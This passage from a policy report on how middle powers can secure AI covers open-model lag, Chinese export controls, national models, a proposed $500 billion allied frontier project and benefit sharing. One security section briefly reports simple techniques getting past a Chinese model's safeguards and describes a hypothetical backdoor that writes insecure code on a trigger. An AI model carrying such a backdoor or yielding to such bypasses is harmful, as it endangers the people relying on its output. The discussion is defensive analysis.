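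The reply is a convincing argument for buying American AI, but not for an exclusive relationship. The Emirates got advanced chips in return for aligning with Washington, and chips on a country's own territory keep some of their value if relations worsen. But Japan and the EU got no exemption in June, despite their alignment. A country therefore has good reason to accept security conditions on the American technology it receives, such as a ban on passing chips to China. It should be much more reluctant to promise not to buy from other suppliers or build a fallback with its neighbours, since it would need both if Washington cut it off.

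## How far can open and national models replace the best foreign ones?

A country that wants a fallback for American AI can download an open-weight model or train its own. Either will usually be weaker than the best closed models. The frontier premium, meaning what users lose in practice by relying on the weaker model, varies a lot between jobs. Last year's model may translate a parking notice just as well, but a team defending a power grid may be much worse off using it.

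Nobody can measure the premium for a whole country, so researchers usually start with the easier task of measuring how far the best open models trail the best closed ones on tests.

### Measuring the lag

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines results from many benchmarks (standard tests) into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. In May 2026 it estimated that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. Its earlier estimate, for 2023 to October 2025, was three months.

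For each day, Epoch took the open model with the highest score and looked for the latest date on which the leading closed model was not significantly better. Because the scores are uncertain, Epoch recalculated the index many times from random resamples of the test results. It considered the open model caught up if it beat the closed one in at least 5 per cent of the resamples. This is a lenient test, and the lag grew to six months when Epoch required the open model to have the higher score.

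A lag in months can be converted into points. The top score has risen by about 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, according to Epoch AI, so a four-month lag should be worth

14 × 4/12 ≈ 4.7 points.

Epoch measured a gap of 8 points, roughly the difference between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Most of the discrepancy seems to come from the lenient test, since a six-month lag converts to 7 points. The frontier also moved faster than its trend, with the top score rising from 155.1 in mid-December to 161.7 in late April, or about 18 points a year.

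*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) gives a more recent estimate, based on a different index. On 3 December the best open model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, with a score that Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The best American open model, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind. Kimi's lag had been 64 days when Moonshot published the weights on 4 November. The lag grows by a day every day until a better open model appears, so launch-day figures make open models look closer than they usually are.

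Epoch gives two reasons why its estimate may be too low. Open models tend to do worse on private tests, possibly because their developers tune them harder to the public ones. Developers of closed models also hold back some of their best models. These unreleased models matter little to a hospital, which could not buy them anyway, but they matter to a defence ministry if a hostile state has one.

### Why the index does not show what a user loses

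An average over many tests can hide large differences between kinds of work. The table uses results from Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* and the UK AI Security Institute, as reported in Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026).

| Kind of work | How the best open models compared in 2026 |
|---|---|
| Building website interfaces | Kimi K3 entered a public ranking in first place |
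| Hacking and cyber defence | 6–7 months behind (Epoch AI); 4–7 months behind (the institute) |
| Reasoning about photographs of furniture assembly | About 7 months behind |
| Expert office work | Claude Fable 5 ahead of Kimi K3 by 92 Elo points |
| Finding several facts in a text of a million tokens | Gemini 3.1 Pro found 89 per cent, DeepSeek V4-Pro 41 per cent |

Elo is a rating system from chess that predicts how often one side wins. On the usual scale, a 92-point lead means graders would prefer Fable 5's work about 63 times in 100. That is a clear advantage, but they would still prefer the open model's work more than a third of the time.

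Mozilla also compared the length of tasks that models can complete, measured by the time they would take a person. It estimates that open models lag by 4.4 months on this measure and that the longest feasible task for closed models doubles every 5.5 months, so at any moment closed models can handle tasks about 2^(4.4/5.5) ≈ 1.74 times as long. The difference matters mainly for tasks between the two limits, because both kinds of model can do shorter ones and neither can reliably do much longer ones.

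A hospital has to test the models on its own work to find out what it would lose by using an open one. Suppose a health ministry's two hundred hospitals produce a million discharge letters a year. Doctors have to correct 4 per cent of the letters drafted by the best foreign model and 6 per cent of those drafted by an open one, and each correction takes five minutes. With the open model, doctors would spend about 1,700 more hours a year on corrections, roughly one doctor's working year across the whole system. The ministry could easily accept that. Errors matter more in second opinions, because a model that misses an allergy in a very long patient record could kill somebody.

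A weaker model might answer a bank's customer letters well but miss a new kind of fraud. The bank's loss then depends on how quickly criminals change their methods, which no general index measures.

Cyber defenders have to worry about what attackers can do with open models. Software makers often publish a fix in their source code before users receive the update. Epoch AI found that GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Zhipu, could turn such fixes to the Firefox browser into working attacks for about $1,000 each. Defenders therefore need to deliver updates faster, whichever models they use.

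### The best model or a good enough one?

Leicht argues that in some fields, how good a country's AI is matters less than whether it is as good as everybody else's. Financial traders already spend heavily to be microseconds faster than their rivals, and he expects AI to spread this kind of competition to whole industries. He adds that governments will have to handle large numbers of legal challenges and filings that other people write with AI. In security, if a country's attackers have better models than its defenders, the country is worse off even if its own models have improved. *Against Comparative Advantage*, an essay by someone who worked on the British government's Foundation Model Taskforce, makes a similar argument about markets where a small lead compounds quickly.

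The evidence is strongest for security. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), a study by Anthropic, reports that the organisations with early access to Claude Mythos Preview found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software before attackers had comparable models. Financial authorities evidently thought this head start mattered. ORF Middle East, a think tank, reports that Germany's central bank publicly called for European access to Mythos, and that a Singaporean minister warned parliament not to expect early access to every frontier model.

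The head start is temporary, though. In December 2026, Britain's AISI reported in *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) that the open model matched Mythos 5 on three new simulated networks. Kimi's weights had come out five months after Anthropic released Mythos 5 in June. Defenders therefore have most to gain from the best closed model in the first months after a big improvement, before anyone can download a similar model.

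Customers still spend heavily on closed models. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, put Anthropic's annualised revenue at more than $65 billion in August and attribute its growth to coding and agents that carry out tasks. But they think the open models Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 can now do many of the same jobs.

ORF Middle East argues that open models only have to be good enough, and that Chinese ones already are for most business work. Once a model is good enough, buyers mostly compare prices. Mozilla found in September that the best open model scored three points below the closed leader on a widely used index and cost 60 per cent as much.

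There is plenty of evidence that developers use open models:

- In a 2026 survey for Mozilla, 79 per cent of developers used open models and 71 per cent used closed ones. Half used both.
- Only 17 per cent named weak performance as a problem with open models. More complained about computing costs (27 per cent), security and compliance (26 per cent) and maintenance (24 per cent).
- On OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers can switch between models, Chinese models' share of weekly tokens rose from under 2 per cent in October 2024 to over 45 per cent in April 2026.
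- In August, eight of OpenRouter's ten most used models had open weights, and seven of the eight were Chinese.

These figures probably exaggerate the case for open models. Mozilla campaigns for open software, and OpenRouter attracts the developers who care most about price and switching between models. OpenRouter's data also leave out companies that buy directly from OpenAI or Anthropic, and count a token used to sort emails the same as one used to design a drug. In Mozilla's survey, open models reached production less often than closed ones, by 12 percentage points, which Mozilla attributes to poor tools for running them.

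Still, the survey suggests that many organisations already divide their work between the two kinds of model. The frontier premium is probably small today for most office work in a ministry or a hospital. Leicht's claim about whole industries is a forecast, and there isn't yet much evidence to check it against. Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy base their four scenarios for middle powers partly on how large the premium becomes.

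### How reliable is the supply of Chinese open models?

A country that relies on open models today relies mostly on China. By Raschka's measure, choosing the American model Amazon Ergo over the Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro would add nearly three months to the lag.

A downloaded copy is safe from price rises and cut-offs. When DeepSeek more than doubled its prices for generated text in August, a ministry running DeepSeek's weights on its own machines paid nothing extra. But the copy doesn't improve. If the frontier keeps rising by 14 points a year, a model that starts 5 points behind will be 19 behind after one year and 33 after two. It will write discharge letters as well as before, but it would be of little use for cyber defence.

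Developers have several reasons to stop publishing new weights. Frontier models cost billions to develop, and once the weights are public, anyone may sell access to the model. *Against Comparative Advantage* points out that Alibaba kept the latest two models in its popular Qwen series closed, and that Meta withheld the weights of Muse Spark partly because the model had triggered internal safety thresholds.

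Governments could also interrupt the supply. On 16 October 2026 China's commerce and science ministries published a draft list of 40 technologies to add to its export controls, 23 of them in AI. According to *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026), a report in the state-run Global Times, the draft would ban exports of 14 of the technologies and restrict exports of the other 26. The banned group includes the core technology of large models trained on sensitive national data and of AI agents that serve defence or core government work, which foreign hospitals and banks would not have expected to get.

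The restrictions Beijing is seeking on AI exports would cover running a model abroad if it contains restricted technology, but not using an API to access one running in China, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). Technology already public through open-source releases or papers would be exempt, and new open-source exports would get simplified licensing.

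Kimi K3.1 Pro's published weights would therefore presumably stay outside the controls. But if its successor contained listed technology that was not yet public, Moonshot would apparently need a licence before publishing it, and the government could refuse even under a simplified procedure. The commerce ministry describes the revision as routine and not directed at any country, according to Yicai Global's *China Proposes Export Controls on 40 AI, Biomedicine, and Solar Techs*. The draft would give Beijing a legal way to slow open releases, but it does not show that China plans to end them.

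The draft is also awkward for countries that want control over their AI. It would restrict some models that they could run on their own soil but leave API access unrestricted, which sends users' data to China and is easy to cut off.

American policy may affect the supply sooner. Chinese developers have used data centres in other countries to get access to Nvidia chips they could not import. Under a rule in force since 19 November, companies need a licence for advanced chips used in data centres that provide "significant" computing to Chinese-owned companies, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The US Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs American export controls, wants to stop companies from getting around chip restrictions by renting computing remotely (BIS, 2026).

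If a rule aimed at China limits how much computing power Chinese developers can rent abroad, they may take longer to train and release new models. Users of open models in Europe, Africa and Latin America would then wait longer for improvements.

The rule requires licences for five more countries (Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand), which also makes it harder to run open models there. It exempts many sales to companies with American headquarters, so a Brazilian company that wants to run Kimi on its own chips may have to wait for a licence when an American cloud company in Brazil might not.

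### Security concerns

Critics of Chinese open models have several different worries, and they call for different precautions.

Weak safeguards endanger everyone. In simulated tests, Fasano and colleagues used simple techniques to get past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64 and 100 per cent of the time. The same techniques did not work on Anthropic's own safeguarded models. Anthropic competes with Zhipu, but the British institute's experience with another Chinese model supports this finding. Refusing to use GLM-5.3 does not protect a country from this danger, since attackers can download it anyway, so the country's defenders may as well use it too.

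A model's hidden behaviour could harm its users. For example, a developer could train a model to work normally until it meets a certain trigger, and then write insecure code. Researchers have made progress in finding such backdoors but cannot rule them out. Open weights provide only limited help, because the developer usually keeps the training data and methods secret. ORF Middle East concludes that buyers are choosing between two kinds of dependence.

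A model may also repeat the Chinese government's political views, which matters more for a school than for a warehouse.

Running the model on domestic machines with no outside connection prevents it from sending patient records to China, and a doctor who checks each letter will catch many errors. These precautions seem adequate for routine hospital work, but they are not enough for intelligence analysis or software that controls a power grid. Governments also have to consider how the United States will react. ORF Middle East expects countries that build on Chinese models to face the kind of American scrutiny that Huawei's customers faced over telephone networks.

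### What national models have achieved

A country that distrusts both suppliers can train its own model below the frontier. The four programmes in the table took quite different routes. The test results come from the developers or their supporters.

| Programme | Public support | Size, in parameters | What users can download | Reported results | Known use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus, Switzerland (September 2025) | Time on a public supercomputer | 8 billion and 70 billion | Weights, training code and the means to rebuild the data | Close to Meta's Llama 3.1 70B on general language tests | The telecoms company Swisscom offers it to businesses |
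| South Korea's sovereign model programme (since August 2025) | About 530 billion won ($390 million), at first for five teams | 236 billion for LG's K-EXAONE | Weights | K-EXAONE slightly ahead of Alibaba's Qwen3 235B | LG's staff use an assistant from the same model family |
| Sarvam 105B, India (February 2026) | About 990 million rupees ($11 million) in chip subsidies for the developer | 105 billion | Weights | Ahead of DeepSeek-R1 on several tests | The national identity agency agreed to use the company's earlier voice tools |
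| SEA-LION, Singapore (since 2023) | S$70 million for the wider programme | About 30 billion for recent large versions | Weights | Ahead of leading corporate models in Indonesian languages | The Indonesian company GoTo built a model on it |

Some of the costs cover a single model and others a whole programme, so they are not directly comparable. The Swiss team estimated that a training run like theirs takes about 90 days on 4,096 chips, or 8.8 million chip-hours. At an assumed €2 per chip-hour, the run would cost about €18 million, excluding salaries and failed experiments. Even the Korean programme costs far less than the billions needed for a frontier model.

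Epoch's scores for the models these developers used as comparisons give a rough idea of how far their own models lag behind the frontier. For Apertus, the comparison is Llama 3.1 70B, which scores 125.5, about the level that GPT-4 reached in March 2023, two and a half years before Apertus came out. For K-EXAONE, it is Qwen3 235B, whose score of 144.8 implies a lag of some nine months at K-EXAONE's release. For Sarvam 105B, it is DeepSeek-R1, which scores 139.7, a level that a closed model had passed fourteen months before Sarvam 105B appeared. The true lags may be longer, since developers tend to choose tests that flatter their models.

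Europe's best-known developer is not obviously closer. Mistral Medium 3.5 scored 142.5 in April 2026, a level that OpenAI's o1 had reached sixteen months earlier. Eight days before Medium 3.5 came out, Moonshot published Kimi K2.6, which scores 151. Mistral has since released a larger model, Large 4, but larger models are not always better. Falcon-180B, which the United Arab Emirates produced in 2023, scores slightly below Meta's Llama 2-70B, an older model less than half its size.

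A national model therefore has to compete with a better model that the country can already download for free. Unless it outperforms that model, it has to offer some other advantage.

Language is the most common reason for building a national model. *The Commodification of AI Sovereignty* (Yew, Creasey and colleagues, 2026) mentions the reported strength of Singapore's SEA-LION in Indonesian languages, which Singapore did not need to train a model from scratch to achieve. It built the first versions itself and later adapted models from Meta, Google and Alibaba. Adapting is much cheaper, and each new version can start from a better foreign model. But SEA-LION would stop catching up if foreign developers stopped publishing their models' weights.

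Some governments also want a model that reflects their view of the world. According to Yew and colleagues, GPT-4 prompted South Korean efforts to build national models when it described the ownership of the Dokdo islands as disputed between Korea and Japan. That description conflicts with the South Korean government's position. It is less clear that citizens benefit from a model that repeats their government's position.

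Openness is a stronger argument for Apertus. None of the sixteen notable open releases that Mozilla examined came with a full recipe for the training data, whereas Apertus's Swiss developers published theirs. A regulator or a hospital can therefore check what went into Apertus, which it cannot do with Kimi or Claude.

National programmes also train people. An engineer who has worked on Apertus or K-EXAONE can adapt foreign models, test them for a regulator and judge suppliers' claims. A country would need these skills most if open releases ended and it had to build on the last models it had downloaded. South Korea tries to make sure its teams learn the whole process of building a model. In January 2026 it dropped the internet company Naver from its programme because Naver had used a ready-made component from Alibaba's Qwen.

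### Leicht's objection to national champions

Leicht accepts that middle powers can build decent models by quickly copying what works at the frontier, but he worries more about what governments do afterwards. Once they have paid for a national champion, they are tempted to create customers for it by burdening foreign products with rules, giving tax breaks to users of the domestic one, or making ministries buy it. He mocks a French video-call system that civil servants spend five minutes trying to log in to before they give up and telephone each other. Companies forced to use worse AI to support a national champion could lose business to foreign rivals.

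He also thinks such projects take too long to fail. A government that has put a few hundred million into a model will keep hearing that things are going well, and may put off buying foreign AI until it is too late to get good terms. The finances may also get worse, because the cost of copying frontier models will rise with the cost of building them, while most of the revenue goes to the companies at the top.

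*Against Comparative Advantage* gives the best reply. Its author agrees that access to American models should come first, and had helped decide that a "BritGPT" would waste taxpayers' money. But it argues that a country with a decent model of its own can bargain harder with American suppliers and keep using AI if they cut it off. It notes that in 1969 the World Bank advised South Korea against making steel, and twelve years later called the country's new steel company the world's most efficient producer.

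Steel is an imperfect comparison for language models. A Korean mill could sell ordinary steel at the world price while it learned, but an ordinary language model competes with better ones that are free to download. Steelmaking also changed slowly enough for a newcomer to catch up. The comparison works better for building skills, since South Korea started from nothing and built a model nine months behind the frontier.

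Leicht and the essay differ less on policy than they seem to. Leicht would accept limited support for a national developer if the government did not favour it over imports, and he too sees a use for one as a fallback. A government could follow this advice by funding a national model as a fallback and for research, while letting ministries and hospitals choose which models to use for everyday work. If almost none of them choose the national model, the government should probably spend the money on adapting a better one.

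## What would it take to build a frontier model outside the United States and China?

South Korea got within about nine months of the frontier with roughly $390 million of public money. Leicht (2026), in *The Moonshot*, estimates that a group of allied democracies would need far more, about $500 billion over four years, to build a model as good as the best American ones. He wrote the essay in June 2026, just after the cut-off, and doubts that governments will act on it. He expects some readers to take it as a plan and others as proof that the plan could never work.

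### Why the final training run is a small part of the cost

According to Leicht, the few million dollars often cited as the cost of training Chinese models such as DeepSeek R1 and Kimi K2 is a "wildly misleading" guide to what a developer needs. He accepts that the final training run for a 2025 model may have cost that little.

The same is true of larger runs. Suppose a developer trains a model with 10^26 operations, on chips that each manage 10^15 operations a second and rent for $3 an hour. The run takes

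10^26 ÷ 10^15 = 10^11 chip-seconds ≈ 28 million chip-hours

and costs about $83 million. Leicht's project would have 3 million chips, which could finish such a run in about nine hours if they could all work on it together. The project would need them for other work the rest of the time:

- Experiments. Researchers try out ideas on smaller models to find out which ones deserve a place in the final run.
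- Refinement after the first stage of training. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet were almost equally good at predicting text after that stage, but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's own index of capabilities, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026).
- AI agents that do research. In Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, the company estimates that Claude led 26 per cent of its AI research and development in August 2026. Those agents need chips to run on.
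- Inference for customers.

Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, give an illustrative split of a developer's compute, with 64 per cent for research on more capable models and 19 per cent for serving customers. The example shows why counting only training runs leaves out most of the cost.

A project could try to make up for a shortage of chips by hiring more researchers. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a simple model of how far that would work:

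software progress ∝ L^0.55 × C^0.45

where L is research labour, human or AI, and C is the compute available for research. With the same staff and a tenth of the compute, a laboratory would progress about 35 per cent as fast. It would need between six and seven times as many researchers to keep up. The exponents are guesses, but a laboratory without enough chips clearly cannot find out which of its researchers' ideas work.

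### The $500 billion, item by item

Leicht's estimates for each item add up to between $486 billion and $511 billion.

| Item | Cost over four years | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Chips and data centres | $275–300 billion | About 3 million of Nvidia's Blackwell-class chips, drawing 5–6 gigawatts |
| Political support | $80 billion | Electricity subsidies, payments to host regions, and money for people whom the project harms |
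| Staff | $65 billion | About 3,000 people, including compensation for shares they give up by leaving American companies |
| Existing companies | $25 billion | The most useful teams and technology from developers such as Mistral and Cohere |
| Compute for the first months | $25 billion | Rented chips and public supercomputers, until the new data centres open |
| Power | $13 billion | Electricity, grid improvements and some new generation |
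| Foreign AI agents | $3 billion | Coding help from American models for the first 18 months |

Spending would average $125 billion a year. Leicht thinks the most likely members are the EU, Canada and Australia, whose combined GDP is roughly $26 trillion, so this is nearly 0.5 per cent of it. Relative to GDP, that is about half the size of the EU's entire budget. Governments have borrowed more in emergencies, but they would be borrowing this money for a project that might fail.

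Leicht estimates that chips and data centres would cost $92,000 to $100,000 per installed chip. Woodward and Rogoyski's figures for a cluster of 100,000 chips work out at only $30,000 to $50,000 per chip. Leicht includes a premium because the project would have little experience of building data centres and would have to outbid established buyers. Differences between generations of chips may explain some of the remaining gap. At Woodward and Rogoyski's prices, the whole project would cost about $300 billion to $360 billion. Leicht says that his numbers "might be off by a lot", but he is fairly confident of the order of magnitude.

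Leicht's figure of $3 billion for electricity looks low, because it would cover only about a year at full capacity. Running 5.5 gigawatts for a year takes about 48 terawatt-hours, which would cost $2.9 billion at an assumed $60 per megawatt-hour. Correcting this would hardly change the total, and getting connected to the grid quickly may be harder than paying for the power. Leicht would spread the data centres among places with spare capacity, such as Scandinavia, Spain, France and Australia. He points out that Germany built terminals for liquefied gas within ten months in 2022.

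Staff would be expensive because the project could not offer them shares that might soar in value. Leicht allows about $40 billion over four years for 3,000 technical staff, or $3.3 million each per year. He budgets another $10 billion for 150 senior researchers, although the salaries he suggests, $5–8 million a year, would total less than $5 billion.

He wants most of the engineers to come from American developers, partly because of what they already know. Researchers take techniques with them when they change jobs, which he calls "basically somewhat legal industrial espionage". But he expects this to get harder, because developers now share less information internally and AI agents do more of the work.

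### How this compares with Anthropic's spending

Anthropic spent almost $10 billion on chips, data centres and related infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, according to Josh You's *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*. That is close to $40 billion a year, compared with $433 million in 2023. Leicht's project would spend about $80 billion a year on chips, data centres, rented compute and power, twice Anthropic's current rate. But if Anthropic's spending keeps quadrupling every year, it will reach that level in about six months.

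Anthropic's contracts suggest that Leicht's total is not excessive. The company expects to incur $451.6 billion in costs under purchase and lease agreements by the end of 2030, nearly all for computing, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026). That averages more than $100 billion a year. But much of this capacity will serve paying customers, whom the joint project would not have at first, and Anthropic can withdraw from some of the contracts.

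Renting chips at short notice is expensive even for a large developer. Anthropic's third-quarter compute bill included $5 billion of short-term capacity, which cost considerably more than similar capacity under multi-year contracts, according to TMTPost's *Anthropic第三季度算力及基础设施支出达99亿美元，占营收58%* (2026). The joint project would have to rent in the same market until its own data centres opened.

The project would differ most from an American developer in its revenue. Anthropic took in $16.96 billion in the third quarter and made an operating loss of $567 million, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026). Its customers therefore paid nearly all of its running costs. By August, OpenAI and Anthropic together had revenue of about $105 billion a year, according to *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026).

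Taxpayers would have to cover the joint project's costs until it found customers. Leicht would first use the model for government and high-security work, and then perhaps push private companies in member countries to use it. He has criticised governments for doing this with weak national models, but thinks it could be justified for a real frontier model because users would lose little by switching.

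The $500 billion would also only get the project to the frontier. Leicht estimates that a new frontier system stays useful for about three months before others overtake it, so member governments might have to keep paying after the first four years. xAI, for example, was well funded but fell behind, and it was renting one of its computing clusters to Anthropic for $1.25 billion a month.

### Does more efficient training make catching up cheaper?

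Anthropic's Kaplan (2026) writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most of the Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, and that public estimates of their training compute have usually been too high. LessWrong user backslashN (2026) reports in *backslashN's Shortform* that a colleague of Kaplan's clarified that the 10^26 figure includes the refinement after the first stage of training.

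"Most" leaves room for exceptions, and a commenter on that post suspects that the largest models, Mythos and Fable, used more. Our World in Data gives an estimate of about 9.4 × 10^26 operations for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, more than nine times Kaplan's figure. Even so, many governments could afford a run of 10^26 operations if it costs around $83 million.

Matching a given model also gets cheaper quickly. Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* estimates that developers need about six times less training compute each year to reach the same capability. At that rate, the cost of renting enough compute to match a model that takes 10^26 operations to train today would fall from $83 million to $2.3 million in two years.

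*Catch up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year*, a post on LessWrong, suggests that the compute needed to reach a given capability could fall by as much as sixtyfold a year for developers who are catching up. A reader objected that the result depends heavily on Llama 3.1 405B and Grok 3, whose developers used huge amounts of compute to make up for inefficient methods, so later models looked very efficient in comparison.

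These savings help a country build a model that matches last year's best, but they help much less with catching up, because the leading developers use the same improvements to move further ahead. Kaplan still calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research.

Some improvements are also hard to find without a large cluster. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives a hypothetical example in which a new design makes a small training run 1.1 times as efficient but a much larger run four times as efficient. A laboratory with only enough compute for the small run might well abandon the idea. It could copy the design if somebody published it, but American developers increasingly keep their methods secret.

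The frontier may also be moving faster. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, studied how much Anthropic's AI speeds up the company's research. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, concludes from METR's report that Anthropic is probably progressing at least twice as fast as it did before AI contributed much. METR attributed 80 per cent of the acceleration to AI. Tadepalli thinks the true share is below half, because Anthropic was probably also giving its researchers more compute. Either explanation would put a newcomer at a disadvantage, because it would start with much less compute and without strong AI agents of its own.

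A cheaper aim would be to stay a few months behind the frontier. Chinese developers manage this with far less compute. Parrack (2026) estimates in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* that the United States has about nine times as much AI compute as China, while Song and colleagues' figures put the ratio nearer five to one. Leicht thinks staying slightly behind is the wrong goal for a joint project. If the United States kept its best models secret, followers could neither study them nor train on their answers, and countries could buy the models if it kept selling them.

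A cut-off might last only a few weeks or cover only a few models, as it did in June, and a model several months behind would then be a useful fallback. But a country can already download such a model for free, so the need for a fallback is not a reason to spend $500 billion.

### Three ways to organise a joint project

Leicht's proposal resembles Airbus, the aircraft maker that several European governments built up together. Others would prefer a shared laboratory like CERN, the particle physics centre near Geneva. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes an American-led partnership with allies and companies. Some details of the CERN design in the table come from how CERN itself works.

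| | Airbus-like company | CERN-like laboratory | American-led partnership |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who pays | Governments at first, with private investors joining later | Governments, roughly in proportion to national income | The United States, its allies, technology companies and investors |
| Who owns the model | A company in which the member governments hold shares | The laboratory, for its members | Unsettled, but the US government has the final say |
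| Who may use it | Members, with guaranteed but lower-ranking access for other countries that pay | Researchers in member countries, and perhaps everybody | The United States first, then allies |
| What discourages leaving | A member that leaves early loses its money and shares | A member loses its access, but can leave after giving notice | An ally loses its access, and perhaps its supply of advanced chips |

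CERN is an attractive precedent because particle accelerators also became too expensive for small countries to build alone. However, Belfield notes that CERN's research has no significant military use, so even rival states could work there together. The members of an AI laboratory would have to decide who could use a model that finds flaws in critical software, because publishing it would also give it to attackers. In 2024 the European Commission was reportedly considering a CERN-inspired programme of €100 billion over five to seven years. That would have cost less than a fifth as much per year as Leicht's project.

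Belfield models an American-led partnership on the F-35 fighter aircraft programme, in which allies share the cost and those that contribute more get better access to the technology and more right to bid for the work. He compares such a partnership with a private project and a national one on seven criteria. He ranks it first on five, including safety and legitimacy, but behind a national project on security and last on feasibility. The rankings are his own judgments, made almost two years before the cut-off.

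This design has a weakness for allies worried about losing access. The data centres would be in the United States, American agencies would run the security, and allies would be consulted but have no formal vote. Belfield himself mentions that Britain and Canada contributed scientists to the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bomb, and that the United States denied them access to the bomb after the war. An American-led project could give allies early use of better models, but they would still depend on the United States.

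An Airbus-like company would deal with this problem more directly, since its members would own the model and the computers. Leicht would put a small group of leading researchers in charge and organise the company like an American developer. Each government would appoint a senior official to explain the project to ministers and the ministers' concerns to the researchers. He would not build it around Mistral or the merged Cohere and Aleph Alpha, because he doubts top researchers would join companies they think have failed at the frontier. He also has little faith in the EU's existing plans, and says the Commission has diluted its ideas for large AI data centres and a frontier AI initiative.

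The countries most willing to join may not be the ones the project needs most. Japan and South Korea make crucial chipmaking materials and memory, and Britain has many skilled researchers, but Leicht doubts that any of the three would reliably join without the United States, which they depend on for their security. Belfield has the same worry about the East Asian allies, and thinks a project without the United States is useful mainly as leverage to get a proper role in an American one.

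### What could stop the project

The main obstacle is that the project would need three million American chips. Leicht said in an interview (Reed, 2026) that expecting the US government to allow their export was "very, very unrealistic in the long term". Washington had just restricted Fable 5 because of its hacking abilities, and was unlikely to want to supply the chips for an equivalent model that it could not control.

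Leicht responds that Nvidia wants more customers and has influence in Washington, and that the coalition could threaten to withhold chipmaking machines and materials if the United States blocked the chips.

Such threats work slowly, but the delay matters less here than when a supplier switches off a model. Chips the project had already installed would keep working, and it would be buying more over several years anyway. The threat would be much weaker without Japan and South Korea, though, and the coalition would use up its bargaining power protecting one project. The US government could also respond with tariffs or by withholding military intelligence. Leicht admits that AI policy offers no way to counter this.

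The project would also be vulnerable because it would need American coding agents until it had built its own. Anthropic already limits the use of its most advanced models for developing rival frontier models. The project might get a contract with another company, but the US government could cut off that access too.

The United States could also persuade members to leave, for example by offering one large data centres and an exemption from export controls. Requiring members to forfeit their shares if they leave would discourage this. That would probably be enough to keep a country from accepting an offer of investment, but one that feared losing American military protection might leave anyway.

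Leicht told Reed that the price would rise by about $100 billion for every six months governments waited. At that rate, it had reached $600 billion by December 2026. He thinks the project might deploy a frontier model within two years of its launch if things went well. He sets aside $80 billion for political support because governments would have to keep funding the project through elections while voters worried about jobs and electricity prices.

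Even a successful project could make AI more dangerous by adding another competitor at the frontier. In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that developers agree not to advance past certain limits until they can understand and monitor their models well enough. Kaplan wants to work with other developers on shared measures for this, although he sees problems with the one Pachocki suggested. A coalition that had spent hundreds of billions on catching up would be under great pressure to refuse such limits, at least until it caught up.

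Leicht replies that a publicly funded project would have less reason to rush out addictive or harmful consumer products. Belfield argues that when several governments share a project, it is harder for one leader to make a dangerous decision in secret. Both points have some merit, but Belfield also expects his American-led partnership to be safer because it would be far enough ahead to take its time. That reason would not apply to a coalition without the United States, which would start well behind.

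### Bets on a different technical approach

A country could instead fund researchers who hope to develop AI without needing so much compute. Two well-known examples are AMI, the Paris company of the AI pioneer Yann LeCun, and LawZero, a Montreal non-profit founded by Yoshua Bengio. AMI works on "world models", which learn to predict how a physical situation will change. LawZero wants to build AI that can explain and predict things without pursuing goals of its own.

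Leicht considers both unlikely to succeed. Nobody knows whether either approach will match current models on the tasks that matter most. He also thinks that if a better approach exists, a frontier developer with more chips and researchers will probably find it first.

Kaplan's account gives some support to such bets. He writes that better algorithms have contributed more than anything else to recent gains in capability, and a small laboratory can have a good idea. Keeping the advantage would be harder, because if the idea worked, an American developer could test it on a much larger cluster and might be selling a better version within months. The small laboratory could keep its method secret for a time, but it would still need a lot of compute to turn it into a product.

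The main attraction of such laboratories is their low cost. A government coalition could give them $5 billion over four years, 1 per cent of the cost of Leicht's project. LawZero's work might also make other developers' models safer, even if LawZero never produced a competitive model. These are good reasons to fund some of this research, but a country would still need another source of AI while it waited for results.

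## What would sharing AI's benefits internationally consist of?

Most countries could contribute little to a $500 billion frontier project, and many would struggle to find engineers even to adapt a foreign model. The benefits these countries get from AI depend largely on what frontier states, developers and donors are willing to share. *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning et al., 2025) groups the proposals by what is shared: resources for developing AI, access to finished systems, or money.

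### Who uses AI now

Microsoft regularly estimates how many working-age people use generative AI, such as chatbots and image generators. It compares the Global North with the Global South, roughly the richer and the poorer countries.

| Period | World | Global North | Global South | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January–June 2025 | 15.1% | 22.9% | 13.1% | 9.8 |
| July–December 2025 | 16.3% | 24.7% | 14.1% | 10.6 |
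| January–March 2026 | 17.8% | 27.5% | 15.4% | 12.1 |
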